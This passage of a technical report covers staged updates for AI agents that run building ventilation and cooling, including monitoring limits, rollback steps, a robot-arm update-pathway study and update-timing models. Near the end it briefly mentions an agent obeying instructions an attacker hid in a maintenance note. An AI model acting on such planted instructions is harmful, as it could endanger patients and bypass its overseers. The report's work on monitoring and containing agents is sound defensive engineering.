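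A yearly check suits equipment that wears out slowly. NHS Scotland expects performance to decline gradually over a typical life of 20 years, and treats any rapid change as a likely failure of a component or the control software. If a supplier updates an agent every month, a yearly check will cover only one of the twelve versions. A hospital should therefore repeat the pressure measurements after each tier 4 update and keep the yearly check for the fans, ducts and doors.

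### What these rules assume about software

All of these rules work best when engineers can trace what a change affects. With an alarm panel, they can use a comparison program to list the altered lines, though Hart allows such programs only as a guide, not as a substitute for testing. When a neural network is retrained, engineers can't trace the effects this way or carry out impact analysis under IEC 61508, so the "functions known to be affected" have to include everything the agent can write to.

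Even conventional software is hard to divide into parts that don't affect each other. In a draft for the 2025 code, NFPA (2022) proposed to define a class of cybersecurity software whose presence "in no way affects" the rest of the system. The committee later deleted the definition (NFPA, 2023). The record gives no reason, so the deletion is only a hint of this difficulty, but nobody should expect a supplier to separate the parts of a language model in this way.

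Under the rules, one successful test of a function also counts as good evidence that it will work next time. This is reasonable for a relay, but not for an agent that can answer differently on the same readings. Combinations of inputs are also hard to test, because a matrix that lists ten inputs one at a time has only ten rows, while those inputs can occur in 1,023 combinations. An engineer can read a fixed-logic program to find the few combinations that interact, but in a learned agent any of them might interact.

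If the supplier fixes an agent's fault by retraining it or rewriting its prompt, the whole test sequence has to start again, because the repair is a new update and may have broken something that passed earlier. *NFPA 4, a new world of integration testing is here*, from the US National Fire Sprinkler Association, explains that a fault found during an integrated test does not require a full retest because engineers can repair and retest that fault individually, which makes sense for a fault such as a loose wire.

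The interlocks, alarms and manual switches around the agent are still fixed equipment, and the existing rules suit them well. That is a strong reason to keep them simple and outside the agent's reach.

### Monitoring after the change

Engineers should set the alarm limits before the update, while they have no results to defend. If they wait, whatever the candidate does in its first week will start to look normal. The limits for update C might be as follows.

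| What to watch | Limit | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure difference with the door closed | Below 8 pascals for a minute, or any reversal | Immediate rollback |
| Age of the newest pressure reading | More than 30 seconds | Fixed safe mode |
| Daily average pressure difference | Cumulative shortfall above 3 | Investigation the same day |
| Fan speed needed to hold 10 pascals | 10% above its value at the start | Inspection of the filter and fan |
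| Manual overrides by staff | Any | An engineer asks why |

Limits that are too tight cause false alarms. Twelve rooms with an average recorded every 15 minutes produce 1,152 readings a day. If the readings are normally distributed and the limit is three standard deviations below the average, chance alone produces about 1.6 false alarms a day, and within a month staff may stop responding. Loosening the limit to stop the false alarms is another update and needs its own tier.

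Slow drift can stay inside a fixed limit for ever. A cumulative sum catches it by adding up small daily shortfalls:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + 10 − xₜ − 0.5)

Here xₜ is the day's average pressure difference, and the 0.5 allows for ordinary variation. If the average falls to 9 pascals and stays there, it never reaches the 8-pascal limit, but S grows by 0.5 a day and passes 3 on the seventh day.

An agent can also hide a fault by compensating for it. As a filter clogs, the agent runs the fan faster to keep the room at 10 pascals, so the pressure starts to fall only after the fan reaches full speed. NHS Scotland recommends trend analysis to highlight sudden changes, but a good agent would keep the pressure trend flat for months, so engineers have to watch the fan speed as well.

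The watch period should last at least as long as the slowest harm takes to appear. For isolation rooms it should include winter, because an update that passes in September could fail in January. On a freezing day, the air in a heated building is lighter than the air outside, which creates a pressure difference of almost 9 pascals over a height of 10 metres. Only part of this difference acts across an isolation room's door, but the room has a margin of just 2 pascals.

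A sensible plan would have an engineer present for the first days, daily reviews for two weeks, and lighter reviews until the agent has run through a winter and a summer. Two weeks is too short to establish reliability because, by the rule of three, two weeks without a failure is still compatible with a failure about every five days. Michaels suggests retesting live systems every year, or at least every two years, and sampling their decision logs for drift. That schedule is too slow to catch a bad monthly update, but the checks could find changes that nobody reported.

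### Rollback, step by step

The night engineer needs the authority to roll back without calling the supplier. For update C, the order of the steps matters.

1. The engineer sets the fans to fixed safe speeds, exhaust first, at a higher priority than the agent's commands.
2. The engineer removes the agent's permission to write to the fans and clears its old commands.
3. The engineer restores the previous version as a set, with its own prompt, tools, settings and permissions.
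4. Staff measure the pressure at every affected door with a hand-held gauge.
5. The conventional controller takes over from the fixed speeds, and the engineer repeats the alarm and interlock tests.
6. The engineer saves the logs and blocks the supplier's update service, which might otherwise reinstall the candidate overnight.

Stopping the agent's program may not cancel its last command. In BACnet, a widely used building-automation protocol, each command goes into one of 16 priority slots and stays there until someone clears it. A fan, for example, follows the highest-priority slot that holds a value, so the agent's command can remain in force for weeks after the agent stops. Clearing the agent's slot is also risky, because if no other slot holds a value, the fan goes to a default value, which might be zero.

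Rollback does not undo what has already happened in the building. If contaminated air reached the corridor, ventilation removes it gradually. With well-mixed air and n air changes an hour, removing 99% of the contamination takes ln(100)/n hours, or about 46 minutes at six changes an hour. Staff should keep people out of the corridor for that time, and the infection-control team has to decide who was exposed.

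Equipment can add delays of its own. Many chillers have a timer that prevents a quick restart, to protect the compressor. Suppose a bad version stops the only chiller for the data hall in the earlier example, which overheats after 400 seconds without cooling, and the timer lasts 10 minutes. Even with an instant rollback, the hall would go without cooling for 200 seconds longer than it can tolerate. At a load of 100 kilowatts, it would produce 20 megajoules of heat in that time. A tank holding about one cubic metre of chilled water could absorb this heat by warming five degrees, provided that the pumps and fans kept running. The hall needs such a tank or a standby chiller.

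After a rollback, heat stored in concrete still takes hours to leave, and compressor wear remains. The restored version may also overload the cooling plant if every room is too warm and it opens every cooling valve at once. Engineers can avoid this by returning rooms to normal control a few at a time.

### Smooth handover between controllers

Most conventional controllers use a formula like

u = K × e + I

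where u is the command, e is the gap between the setpoint and the measurement, K is a fixed multiplier and I is a correction built up from past gaps. While the agent is in control, the conventional controller's I can become badly out of date.

Suppose the conventional controller last ran with I at 60%, and the filter has since clogged, so the exhaust fan now has to run at 80% speed to move 500 cubic metres an hour. At the handover the pressure is correct, so e is zero and the controller's first command is 60%. The exhaust falls to about 375 while the supply stays at 400, and air leaks into the corridor, which is the failure the rollback was supposed to end.

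Engineers prevent this with bumpless transfer, which sets I to u_now − K × e just before the handover, where u_now is the current fan speed. The controller's first command then equals u_now, and the controller makes any corrections gradually.

A bumpless transfer suits a planned handover but is wrong for an emergency. If the candidate has already cut the exhaust to 375, the transfer starts from 375 and prolongs the leak. The rollback above therefore jumps to fixed safe speeds first, then hands over smoothly.

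### Keeping the old version usable

The old version suited the building when it last ran, but the building may have changed since. In the Swiss office trial, the operators made the cooling water colder. A rollback after that would have restored an agent trained for weaker cooling. Smaller changes, such as a renamed sensor or a replacement valve that opens in the opposite direction, can matter just as much.

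An owner can test for this cheaply by running the old version in shadow operation throughout the watch period. If it starts proposing strange commands or cannot find a sensor, engineers learn this before they need to roll back. They should also rehearse the rollback after any change to the plant. If the model is hosted, the contract has to guarantee that the old model will remain available, because its developer may retire it. If the update also closed a security hole, restoring the old version reopens it.

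### When a fixed safe mode is better

A fixed safe mode uses no learned model. In an isolation room, it might hold the fans at the speeds that gave 500 and 400 cubic metres an hour at the last verification. Zech and colleagues similarly recommend falling back to a conservative rule-based policy when data quality drops below a threshold.

Safe mode is better than rollback when the sensors are suspect, because the old version would read the same false values. It is also better when the building has changed or the cause is still unknown, since the old version may have the same fault. In an isolation room, its only drawback is higher electricity use, so an engineer who is unsure should choose it.

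The fallback state still needs to be defined carefully for each room, because switching equipment off is rarely safe. NHS Scotland wants the shut-off dampers on air-handling units to close automatically when the power fails, but an isolation room loses its protection if its exhaust stops. Fixed fan speeds also become wrong as filters clog, so staff should check the pressure every few hours and set a date for returning to normal control.

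For update B, the retrained office chiller policy, last year's version is usually a better fallback than a fixed water temperature. A fixed temperature low enough for a heatwave would waste energy on every mild day, while the old policy would probably do nothing worse than leave the offices too warm for an afternoon.

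## An experiment on the whole update pathway

Most evidence about the update pathway comes from testing single stages, each in a different system. An owner also needs to know how the stages work together and how many good updates they block. *Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin and colleagues, April 2026) tested nearly a whole pathway, although on a simulated robot arm and not in a building.

### Three skills and three strategies

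The arm's three skills were grasping an object, aligning it with a target and placing it. For each skill, the researchers prepared six harmless updates, such as a steadier grasp, and eight deliberately faulty ones. Some faulty updates used a different command format from the rest of the system. Some requested permissions that the arm's rules did not cover, such as direct control of the motors. Others made the arm move too aggressively or made failures harder to recover from.

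Each run had six rounds, with one new update per round. The first strategy never updated, the second installed every update at once, and the third used these stages:

1. Initial checks compared the update with the version in service on command format, permissions, behaviour and ability to recover.
2. A sandbox test ran the update in isolation, with added noise, delays and failed tools.
3. Shadow operation gave it the same inputs as the version in service.
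4. Activation gave it control of the arm.
5. Monitoring looked for worse performance, and rollback restored the old version if necessary.

The study did not include a limited rollout.

### Results after six rounds

| Last round, average of 15 runs | Never update | Update at once | Update in stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 65.5% | 72.9% | 67.4% |
| Unsafe activations | 0% | 60% | 0% |
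| Tasks that broke or nearly broke a rule | 10.2% | 28.2% | 9.4% |

An unsafe activation is an update that takes control and then leads to unsafe behaviour. The 60% probably means this happened in 9 of the 15 runs, because the reported spread of 49 points is what a yes-or-no result would give. Another table in the paper gives 40% for the same strategy over five runs, which would be two of them. With so few runs, chance could easily explain the difference.

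The researchers also chose how many updates were faulty. If the software picked updates at random from their collection, 57% would be faulty, so a rate near 60% is unsurprising. A supplier with one faulty update in 50 would see far fewer unsafe activations.

Staging clearly did better than updating at once on this measure (p = 0.003). But 15 runs of six rounds provide at most 90 opportunities for an unsafe activation. By the rule of three, zero unsafe activations in 90 rounds is still compatible with a true rate of about 3% per round.

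### How much of the benefit staging kept

Updating at once raised the task completion rate by 7.4 percentage points over never updating, while staging raised it by 1.9 points, about a quarter as much. These figures are hard to reconcile with Qin and colleagues' claim that staging "preserves most of the upgrade benefit".

The experiment was too small to settle the question either way. The difference in success between the two updating strategies was not statistically significant (p = 0.094). Its 95% interval ran from 11.2 points worse for staging to 0.6 points better, and the researchers estimate that a reliable answer would take 25 to 30 runs. They report no test of staging against never updating. The standard deviations were 5.4 and 2.8 points, so if the runs were independent, the standard error of the 1.9-point gain is

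√(5.4²/15 + 2.8²/15) ≈ 1.6 points

and the true gain could be zero.

The comparison is also slightly biased against staging. The researchers designed some faulty updates to perform better on ordinary tasks while behaving less safely, so part of the 7.4 points may come from updates that a safe pathway should block. The paper does not report how large that part is.

### Faults that the researchers designed

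The initial checks blocked 18 of the 24 faulty updates and accepted all 18 harmless ones. However, the 24 consisted of eight types of fault, each copied across the three skills with identical scores, so the checks caught six of eight types. Of the two they missed, one raised the anomaly rate by 0.04, just under the limit of 0.05, and the other made recovery slightly less reliable. The paper reports that later stages caught both.

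The share of faulty updates that the checks blocked depended heavily on the pass marks. It was 37.5% when the researchers lowered all the marks by 10%, and 100% when they raised them by 10%. No unsafe activations occurred with any of these settings, which is some evidence that later stages can compensate for a lenient check.

A check for changed command formats will naturally catch an update in which someone deliberately changed the format. Qin and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend testing with faults that arise during real retraining. Nobody had planned the bug that made Anthropic's programming agent forgetful, so it was harder to catch.

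### What shadow operation and rollback added

The sandbox found 60% of the regressions detected before activation, and only shadow operation found the other 40%. The sandbox missed unstable retrying completely, while shadow operation found eight cases per run. But these percentages are shares of detections, and one faulty update can cause several detections. The sandbox alone made 48 detections per run, twice the number of faulty updates in the collection. The paper does not report how many detections were false alarms.

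To test rollback, the researchers activated updates and then added sensor noise, delays or unfamiliar object positions. Rollback restored safe operation in 79.6% of 240 attempts (48 in each of five runs). About 49 attempts failed, even though a simulator can restore an earlier state instantly. Some of these failures may have had little to do with the update. If the noise continued after the rollback, the old version had to work with the same bad readings, as it would in a building with a frozen pressure sensor.

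### Removing one stage at a time

The researchers also estimated what would happen without each stage. The table converts their percentages of faulty updates into numbers out of 24.

| Stage removed | Faulty updates activated | Unsafe activations | Tasks completed | Successful rollbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 67.7% | 79.6% |
| Recovery check | 1 | 4.0% | 67.5% | 58.3% |
| Shadow operation | 2 | 6.2% | 67.2% | 74.1% |
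| Monitoring | 3 | 10.4% | 66.8% | 52.1% |
| Sandbox test | 4 | 12.5% | 66.5% | 66.7% |
| Rollback | 0 | 8.3% | 66.2% | 4.2% |
| All except the format and permission checks | 6 | 16.7% | 65.8% | 41.7% |

On these figures, the sandbox test stopped more faulty updates than any other stage. Removing it was worse than removing monitoring on five of the six measures, although Qin and colleagues describe removing monitoring as the most damaging change. Monitoring mattered more only for successful rollbacks, presumably because a rollback works better if it starts early. Shadow operation accounted for 40% of detections, but removing it let through only two more faulty updates, apparently because other stages caught most of the same faults.

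Task completion barely changed, no matter which stage was missing. Similarly, a building owner who judged an update pathway only by energy savings could drop a stage and see no difference until a bad update arrived.

However, the ranking of the stages is not reliable. The researchers ran complete experiments only for the full pathway and for updating at once. For the other rows, they took logs from the full pathway, deleted one stage's decisions and recalculated the outcome. This cannot show how the remaining stages would behave if they received different updates. The paper says that reruns without shadow operation and without monitoring agreed to within 2 points, but it later lists independent reruns of both as future work.

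Some of the numbers also conflict. Every faulty update should be either caught or activated, but in each row of the table the two groups add up to 18, not 24. The missing six are probably the subtle faults. The monitoring row is odd because the initial checks had already blocked 18 faulty updates, so removing a later stage should not let three of them through. The recovery check supposedly made rollback much more reliable, but in the one run with published scores, every update scored at least 0.97 on it, and the pass mark was 0.80. The check would have rejected nothing in that run, so removing it should have made no difference.

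### Stricter rules for riskier places

One part of the study tested rules similar to consequence tiers. The researchers sent the same updates through the pathway under three sets of rules: lenient ones for simulation, stricter ones for a real robot and the strictest for a robot working near people. The pathway caught every faulty update under all three sets, so the stricter rules could not catch more than the lenient ones.

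Stricter rules also seem to have blocked more harmless updates. The paper gives "false accept" rates of 54.4%, 58.9% and 64.4%, from the most lenient rules to the strictest. These appear to be the shares of harmless updates that the pathway rejected, since it caught every faulty update and the paper's explanation makes sense only on that reading. If so, the pathway rejected more than half of the good updates even under the most lenient rules, which may be why staging gained so little in the main experiment. But the arm also completed 75% to 77% of tasks in this test, more than with any strategy in the main experiment, and the paper does not explain why.

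The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether graded strictness works. A better test would include faults that the lenient rules miss and the strict ones catch, and would also count the harmless updates that each set of rules rejects.

### Other tests of staged updates

There may be no other controlled test of a full pathway. The closest is a partial test by the same group, *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), which used a different simulator and skills that the group had actually retrained. A test before release rejected all 12 versions that the group had deliberately made worse, though the group says the way it set the threshold nearly guaranteed this. The test also rejected 22.5% of sound versions. A monitor for drops in performance after release caught 9 of 12 bad versions. The three it missed were all the bad versions in one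 run.

The same paper reports a problem that can affect any safety score. A protective layer reduced rule violations by 98% to 100% on five tasks, but mostly by cancelling the robot's movements, so the robot never completed a task. The researchers had placed a forbidden zone across the middle of its workspace and had at first counted only violations. Similarly, an update pathway that rejects every update would have no unsafe activations, just as the strategy of never updating had none. Owners also need to count the good updates that get through.

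Other work covers parts of the process or proposes procedures. *AgentDevel* (2026) promotes or discards versions by counting test cases that used to pass and now fail, which is an offline test. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) says that staged release of models under changing conditions has had little formal study. It warns that the change that prompted retraining may also have corrupted the new version. In a building, a failing temperature sensor could make an agent perform badly, and retraining on that sensor's readings would teach the new version the same error.

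### What could carry over to buildings

The format and permission checks should transfer best, because they compare lists and do not depend on how a robot or room behaves. A hospital should make the permission check a strict yes or no, though. Qin and colleagues rely partly on a score for how much of an update's possible behaviour the existing rules cover, with a pass mark of 0.90. If update C added 24 fan settings to an agent that already controlled 600 points, 96% of its points would be old, and a similar score would let the update pass. The paper's other requirement, that no high-risk behaviour be left without a rule, is the one that matters for update C.

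The finding that different stages catch different faults probably transfers too, since it agrees with the separate evidence on each stage. The percentages do not transfer, because they depend on the mix of faults, the pass marks and a task that a simulator can repeat quickly.

The initial checks, sandbox and shadow stages together took about 7 milliseconds per update in a simple simulation, and 2 to 5 seconds with realistic physics. The paper describes its test bed as the physics version, but its timing table lists a run of the main comparison at 89 milliseconds, so it is unclear which version produced the results. Both are far faster than testing in a real building. At the planned 150 tasks per run, 15 runs of each of the three strategies make 6,750 tasks, which would take more than 18 years if each task were a day of cooling.

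The shadow results probably transfer least well to buildings. The candidate's simulated world was as accurate as the "real" one because both were simulations, whereas a building's digital twin may have the wrong heat capacity. A failed grasp is also obvious within seconds, while an infection caused by poor ventilation may take weeks to appear.

A building test would also have to measure the changeover itself. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that manage computer networks, notes that a change can be correct once complete but unsafe while someone is applying it. The handover of an isolation room's fans is an example in a building. The survey recommends specifying in advance which readings should trigger a rollback, what the rollback does and how quickly it must happen.

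Researchers could run such an experiment on BOPTEST's simulated buildings, with faults written by people who have not seen the checks. They could then repeat a few cases in an empty wing to see how well the simulated results match those from a real building.

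## Fast updates against safe updates

Every day that a good update spends in testing, the building runs without it. In the robot-arm experiment, staging kept only about a quarter of the improvement that came from installing every update immediately. A hospital might accept that loss to protect its isolation rooms, but accepting it for an office chiller makes little sense. Delay can also be dangerous if the update closes a security hole that attackers already use.

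### The case for updating quickly

Small updates are easier to understand and correct than large ones. Suppose a supplier makes twelve changes a year, each with a 5% chance of causing a fault. If it releases one a month and a room starts to overheat, engineers have one recent change to check. If it releases all twelve together, the release has a 46% chance (1 − 0.95¹²) of containing at least one faulty change. When a fault appears, engineers have to check twelve changes, plus 66 pairs of changes that might be interfering with each other, and a rollback removes the good changes along with the bad one.

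Keeping the old version in service may also cause harm, though nobody reports that harm as an update failure. Suppose a data hall has ten real cooling faults a year. The current alarm filter dismisses 5% of them as false alarms, and an updated filter would dismiss 1%. If each missed fault costs $100,000, keeping the old filter costs an extra $40,000 a year, or about $110 a day.

Buildings change, so an agent that nobody updates can slowly become less suited to its building. Frequent updates also keep staff in practice, while a team that installs one update a year will probably attempt its first real rollback in an emergency.

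### The case for leaving a working system alone

Installing an update is a hazard even if the new software is perfect. A technician can send a valve the wrong command or forget to restore a permission. Suppose such mistakes cause an outage once in every 500 installations. Over ten years, a building with monthly updates has a 21% chance of at least one such outage, compared with 2% for a building with yearly updates.

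The case for small updates also depends on small edits having small effects. That is a reasonable assumption for a timetable or a fixed rule, but a doubtful one for a learned agent. A supplier that retrains its agent every month is in effect delivering twelve new controllers a year. If the March version causes trouble, engineers know which version to restore, but they may not know what went wrong inside the model.

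Testing capacity is also limited. The full test sequence for update C takes several days and needs empty isolation rooms. If a hospital had to repeat it every month, staff would soon be tempted to skip steps, and that may be worse than following a shorter pathway properly.

Both cases are strong, but they apply to different updates. To decide on a particular update, an owner needs to know how quickly staging finds faults, how much harm a missed fault could do and what is lost with each day of delay.

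### A model of the best wait

Suppose a harmful update would cost C. Before staging, the update has a probability p of being harmful in a way that nobody has detected. Staging reduces that probability at a rate k per day, and each day of delay costs d. The expected cost of waiting t days is

L(t) = d·t + p·C·e^(−kt)

The first term grows as the owner waits and the second shrinks. The total is lowest where its slope is zero:

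L′(t) = d − k·p·C·e^(−kt) = 0

which gives

t* = (1/k) ln(kpC/d)

At the start, staging reduces expected harm by kpC dollars a day. If kpC is no more than d, even the first day of staging costs more than it saves. Later days save less, so the best wait is zero.

The table uses p = 0.05 and k = 0.1, so staging removes roughly a tenth of the remaining risk each day. All the numbers are illustrative.

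| Cost of a harmful update (C) | Best wait if delay costs $500 a day | Best wait if delay costs $5,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 0 days | 0 days |
| $1 million | 23 days | 0 days |
| $10 million | 46 days | 23 days |
| $100 million | 69 days | 46 days |

For a $1 million harm and a delay cost of $500 a day, the expected cost of waiting 23 days is about $16,500, compared with $50,000 for installing the update immediately and about $30,100 for waiting 60 days. If attackers begin to exploit a vulnerability that the update fixes, the cost of delay might rise to $5,000 a day, and the owner should then install the update at once.

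A tenfold increase in harm adds only 23 days to the best wait, because each extra day of staging removes less risk than the day before. Better tests have a larger effect. If k doubles to 0.2, the best wait for the $1 million harm falls from 23 days to 15, and the expected cost falls to about $10,000. Spending on faster fault-finding can therefore make updates both quicker and safer.

The formula can mislead owners whose tests are poor. If k is only 0.01, the best wait for the $1 million harm is zero, because staging finds too little to justify the delay. The update may still be unsafe, and skipping it may be better, but the model leaves out that option because it assumes that the owner will eventually install the update.

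Skipping an update can make sense even with good tests. After 23 days of staging, the $1 million update still carries $5,000 of expected harm. If the supplier's next version replaces it on day 30, the owner gets only seven days of benefit, worth $3,500. The owner would do better to skip that release and use the effort to test a later one. With these numbers, a version has to stay in service for at least ten days after staging to be worth installing.

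Many hospitals will refuse to put a price on a patient's death. They can instead choose the highest acceptable probability of harm, p_max, and wait until the remaining risk falls to it:

t = (1/k) ln(p/p_max)

Getting from 5% to one in 10,000 takes 62 days. This formula leaves out the harm that delay can cause, so an urgent security fix would have to wait just as long unless the hospital had another way to reduce the danger.

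### Faults that waiting never reveals

The model so far assumes that staging would find every fault if it went on long enough. Some faults appear only in conditions that none of the stages includes. Suppose v is the probability of a harmful fault that staging can reveal, and h is the probability of one that it cannot. The expected cost becomes

L(t) = d·t + C·(v·e^(−kt) + h)

The hidden part, C·h, does not depend on t, so waiting does not reduce it. If the original 5% consists of 4% that staging can reveal and 1% that it cannot, a $1 million harm leaves $10,000 of hidden expected cost however long the owner waits. The best wait falls from 23 days to 21 because there is less for staging to reveal. More of the same testing is therefore the wrong remedy for hidden faults, though an owner who worries about them will naturally want it.

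The owner can reduce the hidden cost by limiting the damage a fault can do. If an interlock or a tighter limit on the agent's authority cuts the worst harm from $1 million to $100,000, the hidden cost falls to $1,000. The best waiting time falls to zero, and the total expected cost drops from about $25,400 to $5,000. These savings depend on the safeguard covering the hidden fault and working when needed, so a hospital should still run the stages that the update's consequence tier requires.

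### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike's security software runs on customers' computers and receives frequent updates so that it can recognise new kinds of attack. On 19 July 2024, a rushed update crashed Windows computers around the world because of a fault that months of testing and use had not revealed. Some of the hospitals affected postponed non-urgent operations and appointments.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to February, when the company added a new type of detection rule. The definition of the rule type listed 21 inputs, but the program that ran the rules supplied only 20. The mismatch did no harm as long as each rule accepted any value for the 21st input, because the program then did not need to read it. The 12 automated test cases, a stress test and the first several releases to customers all used such rules.

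One of the new rules on 19 July required a specific value for the 21st input. A checking program approved the rule because it was also written for 21 inputs. On customers' computers, the software tried to read a 21st value that didn't exist, and Windows crashed. Ten days later, about 99% of the company's Windows installations were online again.

CrowdStrike did not detect this fault during five months of apparent success. A hospital could likewise miss a fault in an agent that has seemed to work well but has never had to handle a fire or a failed fan.

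But a different test could have revealed the fault. A computer that received the new rule crashed at the next relevant message from Windows. If CrowdStrike had first released the rule to a small group of computers, it would probably have seen the problem within minutes. Staging finds such faults quickly, so k might be 100 per day. For a $1 million harm and a delay cost of $500 a day, the best wait would then be about two hours, and CrowdStrike could have released the rule nearly as fast as it did.

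The company has since begun releasing updates in stages, collecting data before each wider group of customers gets them. It also gave customers more control over when and where they receive these updates. The program now checks that an input exists before reading it. Like an interlock, the check prevents this kind of crash even if a future rule contains the same mistake.

CrowdStrike describes the faulty file as configuration data rather than code, and as separate from its AI models. The nearest equivalent in a building would be changing an alarm threshold or renaming a sensor, which staff may be used to doing with hardly any testing.

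### A cooling failure during an upgrade

In October 2023, the chilled-water system at an Equinix data centre in Singapore developed a fault during a planned system upgrade, the company told ZDNET in *Equinix's data center system upgrade results in hours-long disruption at banks*. According to DatacenterDynamics' *Equinix blames Singapore outage on third party contractor*, a contractor had wrongly sent a signal to close the valves from the chilled-water buffer tanks, which hold a reserve of cold water in case the normal supply fails or falls short. Some of the halls warmed up, and the systems hosted there for two banks, DBS and Citibank, shut down.

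Both banks tried to move their services to backup data centres, but a network misconfiguration stopped DBS from recovering fully and connectivity problems stopped Citibank, according to a Singapore government reply to parliament reproduced in Mondo Visione's *Oral Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Questions On Banking Services Disruption* (2023). About 2.5 million payments and cash-machine transactions failed. Customers had trouble for almost 14 hours, from 2.54 in the afternoon until 4.47 the next morning. The banks had tested their backup sites every year without exposing either problem.

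The danger at Equinix came from installing the new system, so testing the system for another month might not have prevented the wrong signal. An interlock that kept the tank valves open while the halls needed the water would have been more useful. The failure at the backup sites also gives owners reason to assume at least one other ordinary failure when they estimate the harm an update could do.

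After DBS suffered five disruptions in eight months, Singapore's financial regulator imposed a partial freeze, banning the bank from making non-essential IT changes for six months. DBS also set up a new team to check its changes independently. Singapore Law Watch's *MAS to ensure DBS identifies root cause of recent disruptions* reports that the bank's services failed again on 2 May 2024, two days after the regulator said it would not extend the freeze. One outage doesn't show whether the freeze helped. A freeze also has a drawback, because changes pile up during it and staff may then install many of them at once.

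Neither the Singapore failure nor the CrowdStrike crash involved an AI agent, so they apply to agents in buildings only by analogy. The Singapore analogy is fairly close, because an agent with write access to the cooling plant could send the same wrong signal to the same valves.

### How often to release

If every installation carries a risk, the owner has to decide how many to allow as well as how long to test each one. Suppose each release has a fixed cost F, which covers testing, staff time and the expected harm from installation errors. The supplier meanwhile keeps finishing improvements, and each day's work adds a dollars a day to the value of the next release. With T days between releases, the average daily cost is

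F/T + aT/2

The first term is the cost of releasing and the second is the value of finished improvements that are waiting. The total is lowest when

T = √(2F/a)

If F is $10,000 and a is $5, the best interval is about 63 days. If better automation cuts F to $2,500, the interval halves to 32 days. For isolation rooms, where every release requires emptying rooms and measuring pressures, F might be $100,000, and the best interval would be 200 days.

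This simple calculation leaves out the difficulty of finding a fault in a large bundle of changes, which is a reason to release somewhat more often than it suggests. It also leaves out urgent fixes, which can't wait for the next scheduled release. But it explains why a software company can sensibly update its website every day while a hospital updates its isolation rooms twice a year.

### When to install security patches

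Administrators of ordinary computers have faced the same choice for decades. *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* (Beattie, Arnold and colleagues, 2002) compares the risk of installing a bad patch with the risk of leaving a known security hole open. The risk of a bad patch falls with time as other users try the patch and report problems, while the risk from the hole rises as attackers learn about it and share tools for exploiting it. The paper recommends installing the patch as soon as the expected cost of doing so is no higher than that of not patching.

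That rule differs slightly from the model above, which minimizes total cost. With a $1 million harm and a delay cost of $500 a day, the two curves cross after about 17 days, but the total cost is lowest at 23 days. Following the crossing rule would cost only about $950 more, so errors in the estimates probably matter more than the choice of rule.

The researchers also examined 136 entries in a public database of vulnerabilities from 1999 to 2001. Of the 112 patches they could assess, suppliers later revised or withdrew 20, or about 18%. Three of the 19 replacement patches were also faulty. An owner should therefore be wary of a hurried correction to a bad update, even though everyone will want to install it quickly.

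Half of the faulty patches were found within 17.5 days. If that were typical of building agents, k would be about 0.04 rather than 0.1, and the best wait in the $1 million example would rise from 23 days to 35. However, the average was 64 days and the longest was 500, a much longer tail than a constant k would produce. The model therefore underestimates how long the last few faults take to appear, and an owner should treat them much like hidden ones.

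Beattie and colleagues suggest waiting either 10 or 30 days before patching, because problems came to light noticeably less often after those points. The data are old and the sample is small, so neither number is a good rule for a hospital today. Beattie and colleagues also admit that their advice would work much less well if everybody followed it. Waiting is informative only if somebody else is using the patch in the meantime. A hospital with an unusual ventilation plant can learn little even from a thousand offices using the patch, so it has to do its own tests during the wait.

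Hiroshima University's *When should a security patch be released?* describes a model of the same decision from the supplier's side. The model adds the losses from attacks to the cost of developing and checking the patch, and finds the release date with the lowest total, which again is not always the earliest.

Security vulnerabilities in building systems are common enough to make these calculations relevant. *State of CPS Security 2025* (2025), by the security company Claroty, analysed more than 467,000 building-management devices in 529 organisations and found that 75% of the organisations had devices with vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. Help Net Security's *Exposed and unaware?* adds that 51% of those organisations had vulnerabilities linked to ransomware on systems with insecure internet connections. About 2% of the devices in that group had this level of risk.

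The 75% figure may sound worse than it is. The organisations had about 880 devices each on average. If only one device in 640 had such a vulnerability, spread at random, about 75% of organisations that size would still have at least one. Claroty sells protection against these attacks, and its figures count weaknesses rather than break-ins. They don't show how many owners had a patch and chose to wait. Still, an owner who assumes that delay is safe is probably wrong, particularly if the agent's computer is reachable from the internet.

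### Separating security fixes from changes in behaviour

An owner can avoid much of the conflict between fast and safe updates if the supplier delivers security fixes separately from other changes. Suppose the remote login page of a hospital's agent has a vulnerability. If the supplier repairs only that page, an engineer can confirm that the model, prompt, tools and settings still have the same hashes as before. A short test of timing and connections may then be enough. If the supplier combines the repair with a retrained model, the hospital has to choose between leaving the vulnerability unfixed and installing the new model in a hurry.

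Annex I of the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), as reproduced in the unofficial guide cyberresilienceact.eu, requires manufacturers to provide new security updates separately from updates that change what the product does, where technically feasible. Manufacturers must also deal with vulnerabilities "without delay", in relation to the risks they pose, including by providing security updates, and must regularly test and review their products' security. The Act covers products with digital elements, mainly hardware and software that connect to a device or network, so it is likely to cover many building controllers and the agents sold with them.

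The Act has been in force since December 2024, but most of its duties apply only from 11 December 2027, according to Wikipedia's *Cyber Resilience Act*. Until then, a hospital that wants separate security updates should ask for them in its contract.

Sorena's *security updates vs functionality updates* summarises guidance that the European Commission published in January 2026. Under that guidance, a manufacturer that must act "without delay" may, depending on the risk, respond with a workaround, advice on configuration or a later software update instead of an immediate patch. A supplier could therefore tell a hospital to block the agent's remote login today and send the tested patch next week. These duties apply to the manufacturer and do not oblige a hospital to install every update on the day it arrives.

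The words "technically feasible" will matter a great deal for AI agents. Engineers can usually repair a login page or an encryption library without touching the model. But if an agent obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in a maintenance note, the supplier might fix this by retraining the model or rewriting its prompt. Either would change the agent's behaviour, so the security fix would need the same tests as any other new version. It is often safer to remove the agent's permission to write to equipment whenever it reads outside text, because the owner can test that restriction without knowing how the model works.

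### An emergency route with less authority

Some fixes can't wait for the full pathway, even in an isolation room. The emergency route should restrict what the agent can do before it shortens the testing. The engineer first returns the fans to the conventional controller and removes the agent's write permissions, which takes minutes and limits what an attacker could do through the agent. The supplier then installs the fix after a short offline test on the critical cases. The patched agent can read data and give advice, but it regains its write permissions only after passing every stage it skipped.

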